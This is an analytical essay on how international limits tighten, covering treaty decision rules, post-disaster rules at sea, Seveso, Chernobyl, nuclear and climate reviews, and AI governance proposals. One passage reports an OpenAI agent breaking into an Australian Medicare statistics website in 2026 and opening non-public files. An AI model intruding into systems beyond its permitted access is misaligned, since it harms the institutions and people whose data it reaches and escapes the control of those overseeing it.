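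The effect of a reservation depends on who else has one. In 1989 the parties voted to ban the ivory trade by moving African elephants to Appendix I. Several southern African states entered reservations, but Japan, then the largest importer, did not. Those states could legally sell ivory only to other countries outside the ban, few of which wanted to buy it. Japan, Norway and Iceland all hold reservations for certain whale species, which has let Japan import whale meat from the other two without breaking CITES rules.

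A majority rule also does not guarantee that the list will grow. In 2010, Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in Atlantic bluefin tuna, whose numbers had collapsed. Japan, the main market, campaigned against the proposal, which failed by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions.

### The same insecticide under two treaties

The Rotterdam Convention resembles the Stockholm Convention in most ways. It also has a review committee of 31 government-designated experts, and the two treaties' parties meet together. But unlike Stockholm's parties, Rotterdam's can add a chemical to the list only by consensus, even though a Rotterdam listing requires much less. It obliges exporters to follow each country's decision on whether to accept imports of the chemical, but does not itself ban or restrict the chemical.

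Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is still not listed, although the parties agreed in 2006 that it met every criterion. It causes cancer, and builders in many countries still use it in roofing sheets and pipes. The countries opposing its listing included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam in 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011). At a later meeting, they were Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. Canada had dropped its opposition after its last asbestos mines closed, and it banned asbestos in 2018, but other countries still blocked the listing.

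Six parties opposed the listing in 2025. If each independently had an even chance of changing its mind before the next meeting, the chance that all six would change would be 1 in 64. If all 167 Rotterdam parties voted under Stockholm's three-quarters rule, it would take 42 opponents to stop the listing.

Chlorpyrifos is the clearest comparison, because the parties to the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions considered it at the same joint meeting in 2025. They agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention, but days later could not agree under the Rotterdam Convention to tell importing countries about its hazards. Russia opposed the Rotterdam listing and disputed that the chemical met the criteria.

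The decision rule probably explains much of this, but other differences contributed. A party that objected to a listing could seek an exemption or opt out under Stockholm, but not under Rotterdam. Some delegates thought a Rotterdam listing would add little once another treaty was phasing out the chemical. Others feared a listing would amount to a ban in practice. The UN's food agency treats pesticides on the Rotterdam list as highly hazardous, and Argentina argued that private certifiers then refuse to certify crops grown with them. Observers replied that major certifiers had already classed these pesticides as hazardous.

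The Rotterdam list has grown under consensus, from 27 chemicals at the start to 39 by 2006 and 56 in 2025. In 2025 the parties added the pesticide carbosulfan and certain strong formulations of another, fenthion, after a delay of about ten years. Countries that used the two pesticides had previously blocked their listing. Countries that produce the chemicals make almost all of the remaining objections, and a producer has a more lasting reason to object than a user who can switch to something else.

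Supporters of listing have tried to change the consensus rule. In 2017 they proposed letting 75 per cent of the parties add a chemical, but the opponents of an asbestos listing blocked that too, according to Hazards, a British magazine that campaigns on workplace safety. In 2023 supporters proposed a second list for blocked chemicals, which would bind only countries that ratified it. The treaty allows three-quarters of the parties voting to adopt such an amendment, and the proposal fell just short. The consensus rule therefore survived partly because a minority larger than the six parties that objected to listing asbestos wanted to keep it.

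### A broad ban that nobody can inspect

The scope of the Biological Weapons Convention hardly needs to grow, because the treaty has no list of banned agents. Governments concluded it in 1972, and since it took effect in 1975 it has forbidden its members to develop, produce or stockpile any biological agent in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. This covers a virus that a laboratory designs next year as well as anthrax. The parties have confirmed at their review conferences that the ban applies to artificial agents.

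But the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1995 a group of member states began negotiating a protocol on verification. By spring 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories each year and accept visits to some of them. A new organisation would have investigated suspected violations.

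The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Its officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, since much the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. They also argued that the visits might expose companies' secrets and American defences against biological attack. Supporters accepted that inspectors would miss things but thought that declarations and visits would make cheating harder to hide. Other governments also disliked parts of the text, some because they wanted looser export controls on biological equipment, so it might have failed even with American support.

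Despite the consensus rule, the other governments could legally have tried to go ahead without the United States. Under Article XI of the treaty, an amendment takes effect for the states that accept it once a majority of the parties have done so. The other governments chose not to try because an inspection system without the largest biotechnology industry would have been much less useful to them.

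The parties have built little since then, and the treaty still has no inspectorate. They created a small support unit in 2006, which still has only a handful of staff, while the OPCW has around 500. They exchange annual reports on their laboratories, though many do not submit one. In 2022 they set up a working group to consider how to strengthen the treaty, including verification. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on a body to review new science and another to organise assistance, but did not reach consensus. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system.

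### From blinding lasers to autonomous weapons

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 as a framework with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. The first three protocols covered incendiary weapons, mines and booby traps, and weapons that leave fragments X-rays can't detect. Adding a protocol widens the convention's scope much as adding a chemical widens the Stockholm list, but each state chooses which protocols to join. The parties decide by consensus, which they treat as giving every state a veto.

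In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to depend on them. Armies could still use lasers for aiming and for damaging enemy sensors. The parties tightened the rules on mines in 1996, and in 2003 they adopted a protocol that covers clearing unexploded bombs and shells after a war but bans no weapon. The major military powers gave up little in each case. Later talks on anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions ended without agreement, and the parties have adopted no protocol since 2003.

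Countries began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. By October 2026, support for action was broad. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol due in 2028.

At the review conference in Geneva that November, a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the account of the wording is specific. By Thursday evening the main phrases were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term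 few delegates seemed to understand, and then for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still included negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. that phrase had gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The final decision commits the parties to further talks until 2028, but not to binding rules. Russia objected most openly to such rules, and the United States and Israel also opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Supporters of binding rules gave up one phrase after another to keep these countries in the process, but each of them will still have a veto in 2028.

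### How much of this is due to consensus?

The list changes suggest that consensus stalls a list when objectors don't face a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules changed by consensus in 2019, but Russia knew that a vote would follow if it held out, as objectors to an ozone adjustment also know. Under the Rotterdam Convention, an objector faces no vote and can hold out indefinitely. The official record of a successful meeting looks the same whether or not a vote could have followed.

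Even without the option of a vote, consensus has produced new rules when the objectors had little to lose, as with the ban on blinding lasers. This makes it hard to say how much of the deadlock over autonomous weapons is due to procedure. The United States and Russia want to develop these weapons and would probably have stayed outside a protocol adopted by majority vote, as the convention allows. Such a protocol might have done little to restrain the states with the most advanced weapons.

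A majority of states can adopt a ban without the support of the states whose conduct they want to change. Governments adopted the nuclear ban treaty of 2017 by 122 votes to 1, but none of the nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined.

Majority decisions work better when the majority can carry them out itself. The ivory ban mainly needed importing countries to stop buying, and most of them accepted it. The OPCW's power to name attackers needed staff and a budget. Syria refused a visa to the head of the new investigation team, but in 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. The team could publish its findings without Syria's consent but could not make Syria comply with the treaty.

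Vetoes can also keep a weak limit from becoming law. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and other military powers supported a protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs don't explode until a civilian finds them. About 50 countries blocked consensus because they had already agreed on a nearly complete ban elsewhere and feared that the protocol would make newer cluster munitions seem acceptable. Critics of weak AI bans likewise fear that such bans would make the uses they leave out seem acceptable.

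The refusal gave up a chance to reduce existing stocks. By American estimates, the countries outside the stricter treaty held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's cluster munitions, and the weaker protocol would have required those that joined it to give up their older ones. I don't think the record settles which side was right, because nobody knows whether the protocol would have led to a second round of cuts or given armies a lasting excuse to keep the rest.

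### Leaving the room

The countries that blocked the 2011 protocol had their stricter treaty because they had left the consensus forum to negotiate it. Canada led the first such departure. After the disappointing 1996 rules on mines, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States did not sign after the others refused its request for an exception for the Korean peninsula. In December, about 14 months after the invitation, 122 states signed the treaty. Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, and governments concluded that treaty in Dublin in 2008.

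The Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions are far stricter than anything the consensus forum had produced. About 160 states belong to the first and about 110 to the second, although several members have recently withdrawn. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined either. Mine Ban Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, while Russia alone has held an estimated 26 million.

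The mine ban came close to the sequence that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended, in which willing states agree on strict terms first and others join later. Many states joined later, but the most important reluctant ones did not. Membership offered them no market access or money that could outweigh the loss of a weapon they wanted, whereas states that stayed out of the ozone treaty risked losing customers.

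The treaties have had some influence on outsiders. Far fewer countries produce mines than in the 1990s, and legal exports have almost stopped. The last American maker of cluster munitions, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would end production, citing weak orders and the political climate. This influence was much weaker once a major war began. Both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023 and approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines in 2024.

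After the Geneva decision, some observers and former military officials suggested taking autonomous weapons to a new forum too. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations before the conference. These countries could probably agree on stricter terms if Russia and the United States did not take part. Compliance would be harder to verify than with mines, which inspectors can count and members can destroy. An armed drone may look the same whether a person or its software selects the target, and a software update could switch it from one to the other.

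## Do rules tighten mainly after disasters?

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its schedules of controlled chemicals for 22 years, then changed them within 21 months of the Skripal poisoning. Shipping has a much longer history of international rules adopted after accidents, often many years later.

### Six accidents at sea

About 1,500 people died when the Titanic sank in April 1912. The ship had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard, more than the law required. British rules based the number of lifeboats on tonnage, but the top category, set in 1894, was for all ships of 10,000 tons or more, and the Titanic was 46,000 tons. Shipowners had kept close to the legal minimum while their ships outgrew it, which is what critics of weak limits fear.

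In January 1914 governments agreed on the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which required lifeboat places for everyone on board. The First World War prevented it from taking effect as planned, and a replacement came into force only in 1933. The table compares it with later rules from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

| Accident | Harm | International rule | Years until agreement | Years until in force |
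|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | About 1,500 deaths | First SOLAS | 1.8 | – |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | 119,000 tonnes of oil spilled off England | MARPOL, a convention on pollution from ships | 6.6 | 16.5 |
| Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987 | 193 deaths | Mandatory safety management code | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 37,000 tonnes spilled off Alaska | Double hulls for new tankers | 3.0 | 4.3 |
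| Erika, 1999 | 20,000 tonnes spilled off France | Faster phase-out of single hulls | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Prestige, 2002 | 63,000 tonnes spilled off Spain | Faster phase-out again | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry, capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Within 14 months, IMO agreed to require ferries to have indicators on the bridge that show whether the doors are shut. The official inquiry also blamed the company's managers, but a rule on how companies manage safety took much longer. IMO issued voluntary guidelines in 1989 and made a code mandatory for passenger ships and tankers from 1998.

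The United States proposed double bottoms for tankers long before the Exxon Valdez spill, at the 1973 conference that adopted MARPOL, but other governments refused. After the spill, Congress required double hulls for tankers using American ports, and IMO followed two years later. The EU similarly pressed IMO after the Erika and Prestige spills by preparing its own faster timetables. The spills therefore led to tighter IMO rules partly through pressure from governments with large markets, which could have acted alone.

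The effect of the double-hull rules is harder to judge. Tanker owners' records show about 25 large spills a year in the 1970s, about 9 in the 1980s and fewer than 2 in the 2010s. Most of the fall came before any international rule on double hulls, although MARPOL's earlier requirements probably contributed.

### How IMO made silence count as consent

IMO adopted tacit acceptance because its older procedure had stopped working. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect. Each needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and too few got round to giving it.

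The 1974 version reversed the procedure for most of the technical rules. An amendment now takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. In a treaty with 100 parties, 67 governments previously had to act to bring a change into force, and now 34 would have to act to stop it. The tonnage test protects countries with big shipping registers, much as the original ozone treaty protected large users of CFCs.

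IMO says changes usually take effect 18 to 24 months after governments agree on them under tacit acceptance. The three double-hull changes in the table each took about 16 months, compared with almost ten years for MARPOL itself. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of tacit acceptance, because MARPOL was a new treaty that states had to join. Governments also took less time to agree, but tacit acceptance does not speed up that stage, so it cannot help with rules they have not adopted, such as IMO's stalled climate measures.

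Some recent amendments have deliberately taken longer to take effect. IMO now groups most SOLAS changes into four-year cycles so that shipbuilders do not have to keep adapting to new rules. According to dates listed by the legal service i-law, SOLAS changes adopted in May 2016 and May 2018 took effect on the same day in January 2020, after 43 and 19 months respectively.

### Seveso and Chernobyl

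In July 1976 a chemical plant north of Milan released a cloud containing dioxin over the town of Seveso. Nobody died immediately, but almost 200 people, many of them children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than 700. In 1982 the European Community adopted the first Seveso directive, which required companies that handled large amounts of dangerous substances to assess the hazards and plan for emergencies.

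Later accidents explain many of the revisions, but not all. The Bhopal gas leak of 1984 killed thousands of people in India, many of whom lived beside the plant, and the second directive, in 1996, made governments consider the distance between such plants and homes. In 2001 an explosion of ammonium nitrate in Toulouse killed about 30 people, and the EU tightened its rules for that chemical two years later. The EU adopted the third directive, in 2012, largely because it had changed how it classified chemicals.

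Governments reacted much faster to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. About 30 people died within months, Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 that year, and the number of later cancer deaths is still disputed. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. By September governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond. The notification convention took effect in October, six months after the explosion.

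They could move so quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects, which governments had been unwilling to make binding. The conventions also required little of a country that had no accident. A convention on the safety of the plants themselves came only in 1994, and it sets out general duties and a system of peer review but no penalties.

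### Disasters without rules, and rules without disasters

Death tolls and spill sizes are poor guides to whether rules will tighten. Nine months after the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, the Philippine ferry Doña Paz collided with a tanker. By most estimates more than 4,000 people died, over 20 times as many as on the Herald, but no comparable international rule followed. SOLAS covers international voyages, and the Doña Paz was sailing between Philippine islands. In 1991 the tanker ABT Summer lost about 260,000 tonnes of oil, seven times as much as the Exxon Valdez, but it sank far out in the Atlantic and the spill had little effect on the rules.

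After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors that year and decided to close the rest. Switzerland proposed a binding international rule that would have required countries to upgrade old reactors as well as make new ones safer. The United States, Russia and others opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) lists mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy among events that may have produced no significant regulatory change. It also gives an opposite example, the 1990 American programme that cut the pollution behind acid rain without a preceding crisis. Europe's car exhaust limits and ICAO's noise limits have also tightened repeatedly without a particular accident. The shock of the ozone hole came from measurements rather than a disaster with visible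 victims.

Disasters seem to matter most for rules against rare and sudden harms. Officials can measure every day whether exhaust fumes are too high, but they cannot easily show that a ferry company is careless until a ferry sinks.

### When a crisis leads to reform

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener with other contributors, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in ten case studies. The four chose events that had typically been followed by some regulatory change, so the book is better evidence of how governments respond to crises than of how often they respond.

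In slides from the same project, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) suggests that reform is more likely to be significant rather than cosmetic if officials had already invested in a reform that others had blocked, as with double hulls. It also helps if the harm is severe, has clear victims and villains, and seems close to home, either geographically or because the country uses the same technology. A series of similar events adds pressure and gives experts time to refine their proposals. Balleisen notes that the process often takes a decade or more, and asks whether even the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which killed eleven workers, led only to limited change.

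Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, adds that a safer society may react more strongly to an accident because it finds it more shocking. He also distinguishes stricter standards from other responses, such as dismissing officials, requiring more disclosure, raising penalties or reorganising agencies. A government can do all of these without changing the limit.

A larger statistical test found no general link between disasters and reform. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries that had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 disaster-prevention measures. They compared the floods, storms and other events of 2007 to 2011 with changes in the scores over the following four years. About three-quarters of the countries improved, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters did not improve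 more. If anything, they improved slightly less. Chile and Japan are both rich countries and had unusually heavy losses, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed.

The study is a limited test of technology rules. Governments graded themselves, four years is short if reform often takes ten, and floods, unlike technology accidents, have no manufacturer to blame. But the result is a useful check on histories of safety law, which tend to start from a rule and work back to the accident that preceded it.

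### Learning the wrong lesson

Rules made after an accident can fit that accident too closely. In 1915 the excursion ship Eastland rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, killing more than 800 people. Its owners had recently added lifeboats and rafts because of a law passed after the Titanic sank, and the historian George Hilton argues that their weight helped to capsize a ship that was already unstable. Similarly, double hulls work well when a tanker runs aground gently, but the Erika and the Prestige broke up because of structural failure, which a second hull might not have prevented.

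A government may also overreact. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, mainly because coal plants ran more. Supporters of the closures would reply that the estimate depends on what else Germany could have built, and that nuclear accidents do harm besides causing deaths.

*Policy Shock* recommends reducing both errors by setting up permanent bodies of expert investigators that establish the cause of a crisis and propose reforms. The United States already has one for transport accidents. Such a body can also examine whether a proposed rule would create a new danger.

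Investigators cannot help after a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it. Wiener has elsewhere called this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect the rarest and worst risks partly because they have no experience of them. Even a long record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. If an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none will happen in 50 years. Waiting for a first accident before tightening the rules is a poor approach to engineered pandemics or AI systems that people can't shut down, though it is tolerable for ferries.

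### Treaty texts prepared for an AI crisis

Some researchers think governments should plan for the likelihood that they will wait for a crisis before acting. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026) that binding international rules on frontier AI are close to impossible under present conditions. They think a crisis could briefly weaken resistance to such rules, so they want the texts and powers ready beforehand.

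The plan starts with "off-the-shelf" treaties. Governments would agree in advance on the scope, main obligations and general approach to compliance, and divide the text into modules so they could use the parts that fit the crisis. They could leave the hardest questions about enforcement and burden-sharing until later. The drafts would also include agreed red lines, and crossing one would trigger a specific procedure. For example, if somebody used AI to design a biological weapon, the procedure might be to report the threat.

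Each government would also give itself emergency powers for use under defined conditions. Officials could demand data from companies and temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to court oversight and transparency rules. Government AI safety institutes, which now mostly test models and do research, would gain a formal role in responding to crises. Companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems.

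Wilkinson and colleagues base the plan on three crises. After the 2008 financial crash, governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. The crash had hurt all the major economies at once, its causes were fairly clear, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reformed its own crisis response, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 killed millions but led to little lasting international reform, because governments disputed its origin and the World Health Organization had no enforcement power.

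Three cases chosen for their variety can suggest these conditions but cannot test them. The Kigali Amendment is also an awkward fit among the paper's examples of a prepared text. American officials had a draft limit on HFCs ready years before the amendment, but no sudden crisis led to its adoption. The guidelines that preceded the Chernobyl conventions are better evidence that early drafting saves time.

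Preparing a draft treaty in advance may be hard for the same reasons that agreeing on a treaty is. States that expect others to use the draft in an emergency will fight over its wording now, and the United States and China could refuse to help write it. A weak draft might also be worse than none, because negotiators in a hurry could settle for it even if the crisis had made them willing to accept a stronger one.

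### After the Medicare breach

The AI incidents of 2026 are a small test of how governments respond. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent opened public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government only in September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

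On 10 November, about seven weeks after the public disclosure, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and notify the government rapidly of incidents, or face significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September. One recommendation is to consider changes to criminal law, such as a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

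Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so a government can act without a catastrophe. Several of Balleisen's conditions were present, including an identifiable company and a familiar national institution. The breach may also have added to a law that was already on its way. By 25 September officials were discussing AI laws from 2027 that might require companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

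The reporting duty closely fits the last accident, in which OpenAI took about three months to tell the government. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts to show that there were also delays inside the Australian government, which the duty would not address. In Wiener's terms, the plan consists mostly of disclosure, penalties and a new agency. It does not specify anything an AI model must never do.

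The plan is also not yet law. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations in September, but no international agreement has followed.

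## Do scheduled reviews and scientific panels make limits tighter?

A scheduled review makes governments reconsider a limit even if nothing has gone wrong. Many regimes also ask scientists or engineers to report beforehand. Supporters of weak first limits often count on these arrangements to tighten them later, and the ozone treaty is their best example. But "review" can mean a date for a meeting, a body that assesses the evidence, a duty to respond to that evidence, or a power to change the limit, and many regimes lack at least one of these.

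| Regime | Date | Evidence | Duty to respond | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | At least every four years | Expert panels | Parties must assess the controls | Two-thirds vote can bind everyone |
| US air quality standards | Every five years | Scientific committee | EPA must explain any departure from its advice | EPA |
| Rotterdam Convention | Regular meetings | Expert committee | Parties must consider its advice | Consensus |
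| Paris Agreement | Every five years | UN climate panel and a global stocktake | Each government must submit a new pledge | Each government, for itself |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Every five years | No panel of its own | None | Consensus, on a non-binding text |

A scheduled review does little to tighten a limit if nobody enforces the schedule. The EPA limited lead in outdoor air to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 and kept that limit for 30 years, despite growing evidence that smaller amounts harm children's brains. An environmental group sued over the missed reviews, a federal judge set a deadline, and in 2008 the agency cut the limit to 0.15. Most of the country already met the new limit because lead had been removed from petrol years earlier.

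Evidence can have just as little effect when a few objectors can block a decision, as they do for white asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention. Governments may also ignore scientific advice when they have the power to act on it. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna meets every year, has its own scientists and can set catch limits by vote. For 2007, the scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes of bluefin in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, but governments allowed 29,500. They cut the limit to 13,500 tonnes for 2010, after Monaco had proposed banning the trade under CITES.

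### Fifty years of nuclear reviews

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and five nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The members have held review conferences roughly every five years since 1975. Even a successful conference produces only a political commitment. In 2000, the members agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament. One was to bring the nuclear test ban into force, which still hasn't happened.

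The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, never put the draft forward for a decision.

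Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, since one such issue has now caused three in a row to fail. That might produce more agreed documents, but I doubt it would produce stricter limits, because Viet also described difficulties with other sections of the draft, and the nuclear powers would still have had a veto.

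Unlike other review conferences, the 1995 conference had to decide how long to extend the treaty, whose first term was 25 years. A majority of members could extend it permanently or only for fixed periods, so countries without nuclear weapons could withhold their support for a permanent extension. They accepted one together with a promise to finish a test-ban treaty by 1996. Governments met that deadline, although talks had begun before the conference. Countries have not had similar leverage at any later review. Lockwood and Thomas's model of irreversible cooperation would predict this, since a player with nothing left to withhold cannot reward or punish anyone else.

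The inspection rules did become stricter, but through another body, the International Atomic Energy Agency. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, the agency's board approved a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access. Each country chooses whether to accept it.

### The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle

The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and calls for efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years. Article 4 states that each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Negotiators chose "will" rather than the more binding "shall". They didn't specify how to measure progression, and nobody has the power to reject a pledge that falls short.

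Brazil weakened its climate pledge in its 2020 update. It promised the same percentage cut from 2005 emissions as before but used a higher estimate of those emissions, so it could have emitted more in 2030 than under the old pledge. A later government restored the original level in 2023.

Between rounds of pledges, governments carry out a global stocktake, which compares their collective progress with the agreement's goals. It does not assess individual countries, so any government can accept the finding and expect others to act on it. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023 with a decision that called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels". Governments were supposed to take that decision into account in their pledges for 2035.

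Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much warming to expect by 2100. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the latest from ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026).

| UNEP report | Pledges it assessed | Warming if countries meet their pledges | Warming under current policies |
|---|---|---|---|
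| 2015 | First round | 3–3.5°C | – |
| 2021 | Second round | About 2.7°C | – |
| 2024 | Second round, with updates | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | Early pledges for 2035 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | Most pledges for 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Changes in method, not the new round of pledges, accounted for 0.1°C of the drop between 2024 and 2025, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. The 2026 estimate is higher because the withdrawal has taken effect and UNEP has revised its figures for past emissions. Climate Action Tracker, a separate research project, also found no improvement. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming at 2.6°C if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before the round. Some of those targets would cut emissions less than the country's existing policies, and in those cases the researchers use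 the policies instead.

Pledged emissions cuts also fall far short of what the temperature limits require. Existing pledges would reduce global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), but returning to 1.5°C by 2100, after a temporary overshoot, would take a cut of 45 per cent. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 6 billion for a path that stays below 2°C.

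The gap of 16 billion tonnes would have been 25 billion against the path UNEP used until 2026. On that path, steep cuts began in 2020 and warming barely passed 1.5°C. It is no longer possible, so UNEP replaced it with one that starts in 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C. The new comparison is more realistic, but it makes the measured gap more than a third smaller because governments missed the earlier path.

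The agreement sets dates but cannot make governments meet them. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025. By November, fewer than a third of countries had submitted theirs, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections* (2025). A year later, 167 had done so. Some of the largest emitters may also miss their existing pledges. The Dutch research agency PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) notes that the G20 economies are collectively not on track for their 2030 targets.

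Defenders of the agreement point to the longer trend. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, cites a fall in expected warming from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C as evidence that the agreement is working. This comparison is generous because it sets some of the highest projections made before Paris against a future in which every country keeps its promises. Solar and wind power have also grown faster than even optimistic forecasts, and that growth would have lowered emissions without any treaty. But subsidies and targets helped make solar power cheap, and governments might have adopted fewer of them without Paris. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but it is harder to tell how many of those policies resulted from the five-year cycle.

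The conference did not adopt the draft or any later version. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often criticises rich countries. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) confirms that governments failed to agree on the pact. Three years after the stocktake, the parties could not agree on repeating its best-known conclusion or on guidance about the features of national pledges.

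### Pledge and review in the laboratory

The economist Scott Barrett had doubts about this design before governments adopted it. Barrett (2015) noted that, in theory, a review without penalties is "cheap talk" and should not change anyone's behavior. But in earlier experiments, people had responded to others' approval and disapproval even when disapproval carried no penalty.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested the idea with 195 German students in groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, which stood for cheap and expensive ways to cut emissions. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of this "catastrophe" by two percentage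 points, to zero at 100.

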